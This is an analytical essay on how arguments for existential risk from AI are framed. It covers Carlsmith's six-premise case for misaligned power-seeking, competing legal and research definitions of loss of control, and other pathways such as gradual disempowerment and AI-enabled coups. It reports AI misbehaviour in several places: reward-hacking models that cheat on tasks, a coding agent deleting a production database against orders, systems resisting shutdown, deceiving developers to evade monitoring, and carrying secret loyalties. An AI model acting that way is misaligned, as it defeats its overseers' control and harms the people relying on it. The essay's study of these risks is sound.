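# Should the case for existential risk from AI stay narrow or cover every way of losing control?

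## The six-premise argument and the pathways it leaves out

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord calls such a catastrophe "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", a phrase many writers on the subject have adopted. It would include a world where people survive but can never again decide what happens to them.

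Individual researchers discussed existential risk from AI for about a decade before the idea reached a wider public. In May 2023 hundreds of experts signed an open letter that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, and politicians took up the subject, as Hadshar (2023) recounts in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*. People who share the concern disagree about what the case for it should include. The best-known argument is about AI systems that seek power over people for ends their designers never intended. Some researchers want to keep to that, while others think the argument should also cover catastrophes that people could cause with obedient AI, or that could happen without any AI system seeking power. The choice affects how large the risk looks and what would count as refuting the argument.

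### Misaligned power-seeking

Both critics and sympathisers tend to start from the version of the narrow argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report Joseph Carlsmith (2021) wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The argument rests on two definitions.

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that the designers did not intend and that arises from problems with the AI system's objectives. If a company builds a system to make money on the stock market and the system loses money because it misjudges a price, that behaviour is unintended but not misaligned, since the system was trying to do what the company wanted. A misaligned system competently pursues the wrong objective. Carlsmith compares this to an employee stealing from the firm, as opposed to giving a poor presentation.

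Much misaligned behaviour does not threaten anyone's long-term future. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of them in certain storms. People may suffer badly, but the engineers can step in. If the system breaks into other computers to improve its calculations, or resists when the engineers try to take the grid away from it, then it is seeking power. Carlsmith loosely defines power as whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives, such as money, computing capacity, infrastructure and influence over people. Misaligned power-seeking is an AI system's active effort to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives.

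The usual explanation for why a system with a flawed objective would seek power is instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same means, including survival, resources and freedom from interference. Carlsmith illustrates this on a small scale with an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The rewards depended only on seeing or not being seen, but the players learned to take control of the blocks and ramps and lock them in place because this improved their results. Carlsmith gives the example limited weight because the environment was simple and the researchers were not trying to discourage the behaviour.

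The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help agents with many different goals to reach them, but denies that this shows what those agents will do. An agent usually has several goals and weighs them against each other. Thorstad notes that money would serve many of his own aims, but that it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. Carlsmith's conclusion also requires agents that would not just want some power, but pursue it so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

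Carlsmith anticipated part of this. He lists the step from flawed objectives to power-seeking as one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead, and he grants that training might produce planners that never consider seizing power. He suspects this would be hard, because such a system would have to understand that power serves its objectives and keep ignoring that fact. So the disagreement is about how much a very capable system will care about anything that competes with its flawed objective, which no definition can settle.

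### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They plan, using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also have strategic awareness, meaning their models represent with reasonable accuracy what power over people would let them do. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans in this sense but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game.

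The argument then proceeds through six claims about the years up to 2070. The table lists them in plain words, with the probability Carlsmith assigned to each in April 2021 and the running product.

| By 2070 | Probability, if every earlier premise is true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
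| 3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | about 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with high impact (say, more than $1 trillion of damage between them). | 65% | about 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. | 40% | about 5.4% |
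| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | about 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%, his estimate of the chance that all six premises come true by 2070. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the individual premises, so the report does not show which of those estimates had changed.

The 40% beside the fifth premise in the middle column is Carlsmith's probability that AI will disempower humanity if the first four premises are true, which means that AI systems out of their designers' control have already done a trillion dollars of damage. On his figures, the chance that the first five premises all hold is about 5.4%. The probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on, so he can multiply his figures because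 each is conditional on the premises before it. Multiplying unconditional probabilities would give the wrong answer because the premises plainly aren't independent. For example, strong incentives to build such systems also make it likelier that somebody deploys a bad one. Thorstad restates the premises as unconditional claims and says that he is doing so. This doesn't affect his purpose, which is to dispute the reasoning for two of them, but his versions can't be used in the multiplication.

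Carlsmith's reasons for his probabilities are more informative than the probabilities themselves. He bases the first on his own forecast of AI progress and invites readers to substitute theirs. He gives the second premise a 20% chance of being false, mainly because collections of specialised systems that don't plan strategically, even in combination, might turn out to do most of the useful work. He finds the third premise the hardest to think about. He considers flawed objectives likely because developers using something like current machine learning search for systems that behave well on some measure, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. On the other hand, training selects strongly against any power-seeking that people can observe, ordinary testing should catch many faults before release, and a system that successfully pretends to be safe is a fairly specific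 thing to expect.

On the fourth premise, Carlsmith expects warning incidents that ought to provoke a response, but he is pessimistic about international coordination and thinks the less responsible developers will go ahead regardless. On the fifth, he points to the gap between a trillion dollars of damage, which he equates with about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the disempowerment of everyone. People might well contain damage on that scale before it led to disempowerment. He says he has given the sixth premise little thought.

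He calls the total unstable. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he entered the lowest and then the highest figures he could defend for each premise, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He also says that multiplying a chain of probabilities can bias the result, and that power-seeking AI could cause catastrophes without all six premises being true. The total is better read as a summary of how much he doubts each premise than as a measurement.

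In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. In late 2026 AI companies sell agents that plan and carry out long computing tasks with little supervision, so the second premise looks close to settled. The first premise is much nearer to true than it was. The main open question is whether any system can take over a whole field, such as scientific research or military strategy, rather than excel at parts of it.

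### What Carlsmith set aside

Carlsmith says at the outset that he is examining one very specific worry about AI and that there are many others, including other worries about existential catastrophe. He makes three exclusions and supports them to quite different degrees.

He argues for leaving out misaligned behaviour that involves no power-seeking. A system that does not try to gain or keep power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it will not resist people's attempts to stop it. He contrasts power-seeking systems with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. He finds it difficult to see why people would fail to notice and correct misaligned behaviour without power-seeking before it reached an existential scale. This is a reason to expect less danger from such behaviour, but it does not rule the danger out, and it assumes that somebody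 is in a position to notice and act.

Carlsmith gives no comparable argument about people who use AI for bad ends. They fall outside his subject by definition, since a system that helps its designers seize a country is behaving as they intended. In a footnote to his total, he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit every premise, but he doesn't count scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people or in which misalignment does the damage without power-seeking.

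Carlsmith openly disagrees with other researchers about the third exclusion. In a 2020 framework, Andrew Critch and David Krueger sorted the problem of directing AI by the number of people and AI systems involved. Carlsmith considers only how to make AI behave as one designer, or one set of designers, intends. Critch argues that the case with many people and many systems deserves the attention. Carlsmith answers that he would feel substantially better about the future if the simplest case, with one person and one system, were solved, and says he will not argue the point there.

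Carlsmith's argument does, however, cover slow catastrophes. He says he is less focused than others on a very fast escalation in capabilities, and his fifth premise is about power-seeking in aggregate, which could include many systems over a long period. Some might behave well for years after deployment because rebellion was not yet worth the risk. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which people lose power gradually, is therefore not quite right to group him with the writers who describe AI systems rapidly seizing control. His argument does require AI systems that seek power against their designers' intentions, whether quickly or slowly.

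### The pathways others would add

A pathway is a distinct causal route from advanced AI to existential catastrophe. Four come up repeatedly as additions to misaligned power-seeking.

The first is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that this could lead to existential catastrophe without a sudden leap in technology or an overtly hostile AI system.

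In multi-agent failure, the catastrophe comes from the interaction of many AI systems rather than from the goals of any one of them. Hadshar lists this as a further pathway, alongside deliberate misuse and loss of control. She includes misaligned power-seeking under loss of control, a term that writers define in several ways.

Human seizure of power is the pathway in which a person or group uses obedient AI to take control of a country or the world. Carlsmith himself takes it seriously. In his post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he names misuse by power-seeking people as a long-term risk distinct from misalignment, and lists his former colleagues' research on coups carried out with AI among the work he is proud of.

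The last pathway is dangerous misalignment without power-seeking, which Carlsmith argued was easier to contain. A system with flawed objectives does irreparable damage using the power people have already given it, without trying to get more.

### Three ways to state the case

Someone who thinks that at least one of these pathways deserves attention still has to decide what to do with it.

A narrow argument counts only the risk from misaligned power-seeking. Carlsmith's is one, and so is *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which goes step by step from AI systems with long-term goals to the disempowerment of humanity. A narrow argument makes it easy for critics to see which premises to challenge. Thorstad, for example, rejects the reasoning behind the third and fourth premises, and readers can see how the conclusion would change if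 he is right. But the conclusion covers only part of what might go wrong, and a hurried reader may mistake it for the whole.

A broad argument is one whose conclusion follows if any one of several pathways occurs. It addresses the question a government or a worried citizen is more likely to ask, which is whether AI will end in catastrophe by any route. But refuting one pathway does not refute the conclusion, and a defender can always move to another.

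A separate argument for each pathway has its own premises, estimate and tests. The review by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) goes some way in this direction by treating the problem of power-seeking as one of two arguments for catastrophic risk, with its own assumptions. Making separate arguments takes more work, and a reader who wants a single figure for the total risk has to combine the estimates, which can't simply be added up when the pathways overlap.

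The choice between a narrow and a broad argument can change a reader's conclusions even when the facts are not in dispute. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest, assumes that developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, by 2070. Its model tries to cover every kind of AGI-driven catastrophe without double counting, and puts the chance of existential catastrophe at about 6% from loss of control over an AGI system and about 12% from all AGI-related causes. (Neither figure compares directly with Carlsmith's 5%, which includes the chance that nobody builds the relevant systems. Assuming they are built, his estimate is about 8%.) If a new safety technique halved only the risk from loss of control, someone with a narrow argument would see the risk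 fall from 6% to 3% and might reasonably say that half the problem had gone. Someone with a broad argument would see it fall from 12% to 9%, a quarter. With separate arguments, one estimate would drop to 3%, the other would stay at 6%, and the pathways the technique did not affect would make up two thirds of the remaining risk. The essay's figures come from one model and are too speculative to rely on, but the same divergence appears with any numbers that give the other pathways a substantial share.

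## Defining the catastrophe and the loss of control

A figure such as 6% for the risk from loss of control means little without a definition of losing control. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, found that some researchers mean a powerful misaligned system suddenly breaking out of a developer's laboratory, others mean a slow disempowerment of humanity through growing dependence on AI, and others mean failures of the AI products people use today. A writer's choice of definition often determines how wide the argument will be, because an argument about a laboratory breakout needs premises about what AI systems want, while an argument about dependence does not.

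Losing control is also distinct from the catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues borrow a method from safety engineering that separates hazards, which are states of a system that can lead to harm, from losses, which are the harms themselves. On that view, an AI system outside human control is a hazard and human extinction is a loss. But if humanity permanently lost the ability to direct its own future, that might itself be the catastrophe, even if everybody lived in comfort. Carlsmith keeps loss of control and catastrophe separate by making the step from disempowerment to catastrophe its own premise.

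One imaginary case shows how far the definitions differ. A government hands its budget decisions to AI advisers, which pursue the aims that ministers give them, conceal nothing, and would not resist a shutdown. Over ten years, the officials who knew how to build a budget retire, the calculations become too intricate for anyone to follow, and hospitals, pensions and tax rates come to depend on those calculations. By the end, no official can check or reverse a decision, even though nobody has seized power and the budget may be a good one.

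### Active and passive loss of control

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of the evidence by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, used a definition that would cover this case. It defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. According to Barrett and colleagues, the report recognised an active type, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, and a passive type, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight for whatever reason.

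The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) keeps the distinction only in a footnote, which restricts the section on loss of control to the active type. The main definition now requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The section then examines three conditions: AI systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The budget advisers have no such propensity, so even good evidence about it would not help a reader judge how likely the budget case is.

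The footnote on passive loss of control refers to a chapter on human autonomy, which covers similar scenarios "partly". That chapter's main findings are about individuals. In one clinical study, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Findings like these help to explain how officials might lose the skill to check a budget. They don't show how a government could become unable to take its own decisions back, a scenario that neither chapter fully covers.

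This leaves a trap for anyone who quotes the 2026 definition without its footnote. Taken alone, the definition seems to fit the budget advisers, since nobody can correct what they do and recovering that ability would be extremely costly. The evidence in the section, however, is about AI systems that work against their overseers. (The evidence review by Uuk and colleagues also leaves passive loss of control out.)

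Six months later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) included both types in its definition: people passively ceding control, and AI systems actively undermining control measures in pursuit of their own goals. The definition covers scenarios with one AI system or many, whether accidental or deliberate. The budget case clearly fits this definition, provided that officials have no clear way to regain control.

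A loss of control could be active and slow, as when an AI system undermines its overseers over many years, or passive and fast, as when a government hands its air defences to an AI system in an afternoon. Barrett and colleagues therefore list the speed of a loss of control separately from whether it is active or passive, and they treat intention as a further question. Anyone who argues for including "gradual" scenarios should say whether they mean slow scenarios or scenarios without a hostile system, because Carlsmith's argument already allows for a slow pace.

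### Two legal definitions

Lawmakers need definitions that tell a company what it must do, which pushes them towards events that a company can detect. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these developers must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

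The Code's definition, which Barrett and colleagues quote in full, concerns people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It sets no minimum level of harm and does not require the loss of control to last. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out how broad this definition could be. An AI system that cheats to raise its test score is arguably one that its user cannot reliably direct, and so is a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Neither case would have met the 2025 Safety Report's definition, because the people in charge could easily regain control.

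That reading fits the sentence better than it fits the Code as a whole. Under the chapter's recitals, companies should interpret doubtful cases in light of the probability and severity of harm and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, so a single wiped database would probably not qualify.

The budget case is harder to classify. Ministers can still instruct the advisers, and the company that built the underlying model can still retrain it or switch it off. The causes the Code mentions, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changed goals, are all things a model might do, whereas the dependence in the budget case developed inside a ministry. One word, "reliably", supports including the case, since it's not obvious that anyone can reliably direct a system whose work nobody can check. The Code also expects companies to consider foreseeable uses of their models inside larger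 systems. A regulator could argue that the case is covered, but I expect the company would have the stronger argument.

California took a different approach in Senate Bill 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, enacted in September 2025. AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53* (2025), lists loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers must report, but only where it causes death or bodily injury. The law does not define loss of control. From 2027, a state department must advise each year on whether to update the law's definitions of advanced models and their developers, but this required review does not include loss of control.

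The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An analysis published by the California State Assembly adds that a fall in share value does not count as damage.

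According to a California Legislature bill analysis, amendments to the bill narrowed certain categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. One category still requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Almost nothing in this law applies to the budget advisers, because they evade nobody and their effects build up over ten years rather than in a single incident. If the government were the federal one, an exemption for lawful federal activity might also exclude the case. If a mistaken cut to ambulance services killed people, a lawyer could try to argue that the undefined phrase "loss of control" covers it. The law is a reasonable way to make companies report dangerous events, but an argument about existential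 risk that adopted its wording would exclude passive loss of control without discussing it.

### Sorting by severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues think that a single threshold is the wrong tool, and propose degrees instead. They reviewed 130 works on the future of AI and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four prominent definitions. Twelve of these were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost, and four of the twelve ended in human extinction. They placed each scenario on two scales. Severity is the number of people affected and how badly. Persistence is the difficulty of interrupting the harm once it has begun. From this they drew three categories:

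- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. The wiped database is an example. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion, a threshold that the US government set for national-level events, adjusted for inflation.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as when humanity becomes extinct.

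The category of deviation lets people take a minor failure seriously without describing it as a step towards extinction. The scales for severity and persistence are less useful than they look, because Stix and colleagues had no separate measure of persistence and used the same cost estimate for both. They defend this as roughly right for their twelve scenarios, but it puts every point along a diagonal, so the scales can't represent a disaster that is severe but brief or one that is mild but permanent.

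The budget case does little or no harm, but it never ends and nobody can undo it. It is too persistent for deviation and not severe enough for strict loss of control. It doesn't fit bounded loss of control either, which requires both great damage and a possible way to contain it. Stix and colleagues put human disempowerment outside their scope because its nature is uncertain, so the gap is partly deliberate. Anyone arguing about gradual disempowerment will need the separate scales for severity and persistence more than the three categories.

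*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a simpler division. It adopts the 2026 Safety Report's definition and distinguishes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" from cases where it is "impossible". The paper favours this definition on the grounds that it limits the subject to catastrophic and existential risks, but it also notes that a scenario from which people cannot regain control will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe. The second point seems right to me, and it weakens the first, because the difficulty of regaining control is a poor guide to the harm caused by losing it. Suppose an AI system copies itself onto thousands of poorly secured computers and uses them to mine cryptocurrency. Finding every copy might be impossible, and the damage might still be modest.

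### What people lose when they lose control

All the definitions so far are about controlling an AI system. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start instead from what people want to do. They define control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not already certain to be met, and to reach them reliably. They give the example of a farmer who wants influence over the crops only as a means to a meal, and who brings in a great harvest but cannot cook and so stays hungry.

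Control in this sense has four requirements. People must be able to set goals and revise them. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They need enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs their plans, which Chin and colleagues call requisite variety, a term from cybernetics. The goals of the parts, such as government departments, must fit well enough with the goals of the whole. People can lose control if any of these fails. Disruption alone can cause this, even if no AI system gains the control that people lose.

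In the budget case, the ministers still set the goals and the advisers share them. But the loop has failed, because nobody can tell whether a decision was good or step in to change it, so the ministers have lost control of the budget. Chin and colleagues would add that control is always relative to a person or group and to a level of goal. The ministers might still reliably get pensions paid, even though they no longer have a say in how.

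The drawback of this definition is its breadth. Chin and colleagues accept that people can lose varying degrees of control through AI far below superhuman ability, and that such losses have long been possible. The definition describes well how control fails, and it covers pathways in which no AI system misbehaves. But it sets no threshold of harm, so an argument for existential risk that relies on it needs a further premise to get from losing control of a budget to existential catastrophe.

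In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) sorts the losses into three categories by how they affect people. He focuses on takeover, where AI systems actively seize power, but the categories are useful for other cases too.

Domination is subjection to illegitimate power, where power over people means the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't. A good basketball coach has power over the players but doesn't disempower them, because that power is legitimate. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build flourishing lives, with food, shelter, friendships and meaningful pursuits. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The three can occur separately. Bales imagines AI systems running the rest of the galaxy while people keep most of Earth's resources and live well there. Humanity would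 then be disenfranchised on the largest scale but not incapacitated.

Citizens in the budget case need not be incapacitated either, since the hospitals stay open. They are partially disenfranchised, in one country and one function of government, because the officials who answer to them no longer decide. It is doubtful that they are dominated. Some philosophers hold that the mere ability to exercise illegitimate power is enough for domination, and an adviser whose decisions nobody can check may have that ability. But these advisers do what the government asks, so any illegitimate power might belong to whoever instructs them.

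### The budget case under each definition

| Definition | What it requires | Does the budget case count? |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's misaligned power-seeking | An AI system seeks power against its designers' intentions | No, because the advisers obey |
| Code of Practice (European Commission) | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Doubtful; it depends on "reliably" |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition | No clear path to regaining control, active or passive | Yes, as passive loss |
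| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Yes on the wording, no on the section's scope |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | No clear path to regaining control, active or passive | Yes |
| California's SB 53 (AGORA) | Death or bodily injury, for a reportable loss of control | Almost certainly not |
| Stix and colleagues | Harm, graded by severity and persistence | It fits no category: permanent but mild |
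| Chin and colleagues | People cannot set goals and reliably reach them | Yes, for the officials and the budget |
| Bales | Domination, incapacitation or disenfranchisement | Partial disenfranchisement |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects | Not by itself |

Several of these answers would change if the advisers began to hide their mistakes so that ministers would not replace them. The case would then involve misaligned power-seeking, fit the European definition easily, and fall within the scope of the 2026 Safety Report's section. However, the officials could not check or reverse the budget in either version. Many of the definitions depend on what the AI system did, while those of Chin and colleagues and Bales depend on what happened to people. Someone who wants to know what to fix in AI systems has good reason to prefer the first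 kind, though a citizen of the country might reasonably care more about what happened to people.

### Two ways a definition can spoil an argument

A definition of loss of control can be so wide that it includes ordinary software failure. The clearest example is in a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote. An AI system meets the bill's definition if it behaves contrary to its instructions, operates beyond the scope its designers intended, or satisfies any one of several other conditions. Only the last condition, unpredictable behaviour, mentions harm to humanity. On a literal reading, a bank's chatbot that gives a customer a recipe counts as loss of control.

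A wide definition of loss of control may suit a government programme that monitors incidents, where small failures can warn of larger ones. But it weakens an argument for existential risk. The claim that people will lose control of AI becomes certain, since it has already come true many times, and it no longer supports any conclusion about humanity's future. Stix and colleagues worry that "crying wolf" over minor failures would make people dismiss the serious danger as speculation.

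The other fault is shifting partway through an argument from a mild sense of a word to an extreme one. Someone might argue, "AI systems already escape our control, as when one deleted a database against orders. Loss of control could end humanity. So something that could end humanity is already happening." Both premises can be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow because they use "control" in different senses.

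Bales found an error of the same kind in a simple argument for human disempowerment. The argument claims that AI systems will gain power, that whenever one party gains power another loses it, and that humans will therefore lose it. But the usual reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power concern power to achieve things, which one party can gain without another losing any. A researcher who cures cancer gains such power, and so do the patients. Only illegitimate power over others necessarily disempowers somebody. To repair the argument, one has to show either that AI systems would seek power over people or that their power to achieve things would leave people with less, for instance by using up resources. Chin and colleagues criticize a similar vagueness in the wider literature, where writers imply, without explaining how, that losing control of AI systems leads to losing the ability to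 shape the world.

Arguments about passive loss of control are especially vulnerable to this because their early stages are so ordinary. Getting from one government's dependence on AI for its budget to an existential catastrophe requires at least three more claims: that the same dependence spreads to most governments and most vital functions, that people cannot rebuild their abilities however hard they try, and that the resulting world is drastically worse than the one they could have had. All three might be true, but a critic can doubt any of them while accepting that officials come to rely on AI. For active loss of control, Bales concludes that radical disempowerment requires much stronger assumptions than mild disempowerment, such as AI systems whose goals extend over vast scales and long periods. He considers the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative.

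Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse by showing that AI systems are unlikely to exterminate humanity and concluding that nobody need worry about losing control of them. Both sides can avoid this by stating in each premise how severe an outcome it covers. Carlsmith does so, with one premise about a trillion dollars of damage and the next about the disempowerment of roughly all of humanity.

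### A checklist

Four questions will expose most of these problems before an argument gets going.

1. Who loses control? It might be one user, a company, a government or humanity as a whole. One group's loss can leave another in charge, and as Bales remarks, a cruel dictator losing control of society differs from a democracy losing it.
2. Of what? People can lose control of a model, of an institution such as a national budget, or of the direction of civilisation. If a premise and the conclusion name different things, the argument needs a step between them.
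3. How severely? The answer should describe the harm to people and say how many of them suffer it. The cost of regaining control answers a different question.
4. For how long? Stix and colleagues separate stopping an AI system from doing further damage and stopping the damage it has already set off, which may continue after the system is gone. "Extremely costly" to reverse is still reversible, and an existential catastrophe is not.

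## Deciding whether a pathway is a separate risk

After settling what "losing control" means, a writer still has to decide how many separate risks there are. Two scenarios can sound different but describe the same failure. An estimate for AI systems seizing power and an estimate for companies whose AI managers no longer answer to anyone may include some of the same futures, in which case adding the estimates would count those futures twice. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a danger because it resembles one already on the list.

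### Three questions

1. Which of Carlsmith's six premises does the pathway drop? If it needs all six, it is an instance of the six-premise argument, however different the story sounds.
2. Could it happen if every AI system did what its user or owner intended? This is the obedience question.
3. Would preventing misaligned power-seeking also prevent it? This is the prevention question.

The obedience question can't be answered without specifying whose intentions count. If a company builds an AI system to spy on its buyers, the system does what the company intended but not what the buyers want. The prevention question has to assume that people still build and use advanced AI, but that the systems don't seek power against their designers' intentions. Otherwise "preventing" could mean that nobody builds advanced AI, which would rule out almost all of these pathways.

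A pathway is a separate risk if obedient AI could bring it about and preventing misaligned power-seeking would not stop it. Pathways usually meet both conditions or neither, but one in which an AI disobeys without seeking power would meet only the second.

A pathway can be a separate risk without being very dangerous. The case of the government whose obedient AI advisers write an uncheckable budget easily passes the test, but it is far from an existential catastrophe. Any pathway that passes needs its own argument that it could lead to one. A pathway that fails the test can still matter if it makes one of Carlsmith's premises more likely to be true.

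### Destruction without a desire for power

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, takes misalignment seriously but rejects the usual explanation for it. That explanation is that developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks, gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and so the model learns to seek power everywhere. Amodei objects that this assumes a model with a single, coherent goal. Anthropic's researchers instead find that models pick up many humanlike "personas" from the text they learn from, and he believes later training mostly selects among these.

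He replaces the explanation with a weaker claim. Models develop strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of those behaviours will be coherent and persistent, some will be destructive, and as models grow more capable the destructive ones might threaten humanity. He thinks this claim doesn't require a "specific narrow story" about how it happens. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious machines in the science fiction it has read. It might conclude that humans deserve extermination because they eat animals, or that it is playing a video game which it wins by eliminating everyone else. It could also acquire a personality that people would call paranoid or violent. He says none of these is exactly power-seeking.

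Amodei's best evidence is an experiment on Anthropic's own training environments. The researchers told a Claude model not to cheat on its tasks but left it ways to do so. It cheated, and then began to misbehave in unrelated ways, which Amodei attributes to the model coming to see itself as a bad person. When the researchers told it that cheating was welcome because it helped them understand the environments, the wider misbehaviour stopped. A change of wording shouldn't make much difference to a system that works out which actions bring it power, so the result fits his account better than the usual one. Misbehaviour in a laboratory is still far from a persistent plan against humanity.

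Amodei's pathway keeps Carlsmith's first two premises and removes power-seeking from the later ones. The answer to the obedience question is no, since nobody intended any of this. On the prevention question, though, his examples look less separate than he suggests. A system that set out to exterminate humanity would need weapons, factories, or access to other people's computers, and would have to stop anyone from switching it off. Carlsmith's definition of misaligned power-seeking doesn't depend on where the flawed objective came from, so the system that thinks it is in a video game would be seeking power in this sense once it started trying to win.

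So Amodei mostly gives different reasons for believing Carlsmith's third and fourth premises. These are useful because they largely avoid Thorstad's objection about agents with ordinary mixtures of goals, since an agent that already wants to exterminate everyone has an extreme goal. The remaining objection is that training may be unlikely to produce such a goal.

One remaining case does fall outside the narrow argument: a system that could cause harm without seeking power. Carlsmith points out that such a system is limited to the power it already has, but that is little comfort if a government has put it in charge of its missiles. It could act on a paranoid belief without first gaining more power. Preventing power-seeking would not help, although making the system do what its owners intended would.

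### Coups with obedient AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) is about people who seek power. Seizing a state has always required the cooperation of many others, including soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. AI systems able to do their work would remove that check. The paper describes several ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that other people then rely on. Or a small group, perhaps inside an AI company, could have sole access to AI systems that are far better than any others at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

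A coup carried out with AI requires very capable AI and strong incentives to build it, so this pathway keeps something like Carlsmith's first two premises. It drops the third and fourth, and changes the fifth so that people, rather than AI, disempower the rest of humanity. AI that obeys the plotters could bring this about. A system with secret loyalties could betray the ministry that bought it while doing what a saboteur intended, so any claim that an AI is obedient has to specify whom it obeys. Preventing misaligned power-seeking would not prevent a coup, and might even make the plotters' AI more dependable.

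Amodei separates the two dangers in the same way. He imagines powerful AI as a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and asks what a national security adviser should fear. His first fear is that the country has hostile goals of its own. Separately, he asks whether a dictator or rogue company that built and controlled the country could dominate the world.

The best objection is that an AI-enabled coup may be too limited to be an existential catastrophe. Coups happen in one country at a time, and the regimes they install usually fall in the end. A coup would be an existential catastrophe only if its effects were both permanent and close to worldwide. Davidson and colleagues' reasoning helps show that the effects could be permanent, since a regime whose police and army are AI systems doesn't depend on people who might change sides. It helps less in showing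 that they could be worldwide, which requires a further premise, such as one country or company getting so far ahead in AI that the others cannot resist it. That premise is open to doubt, but even if it is false, a coup is still a different pathway from misaligned power-seeking.

Coups may also raise the chance of an AI takeover. People planning a secret coup have reason to keep their AI systems away from outside inspectors, who are among the people most likely to notice that a system has goals of its own.

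### The Production Web

The disputes are mainly about pathways where, unlike in a coup, nobody seems to be to blame, because the harm comes from the way companies, countries or AI systems interact. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several such stories ("multipolar" means that there are many powerful actors). The comments on it include a detailed argument that such failures are misalignment after all.

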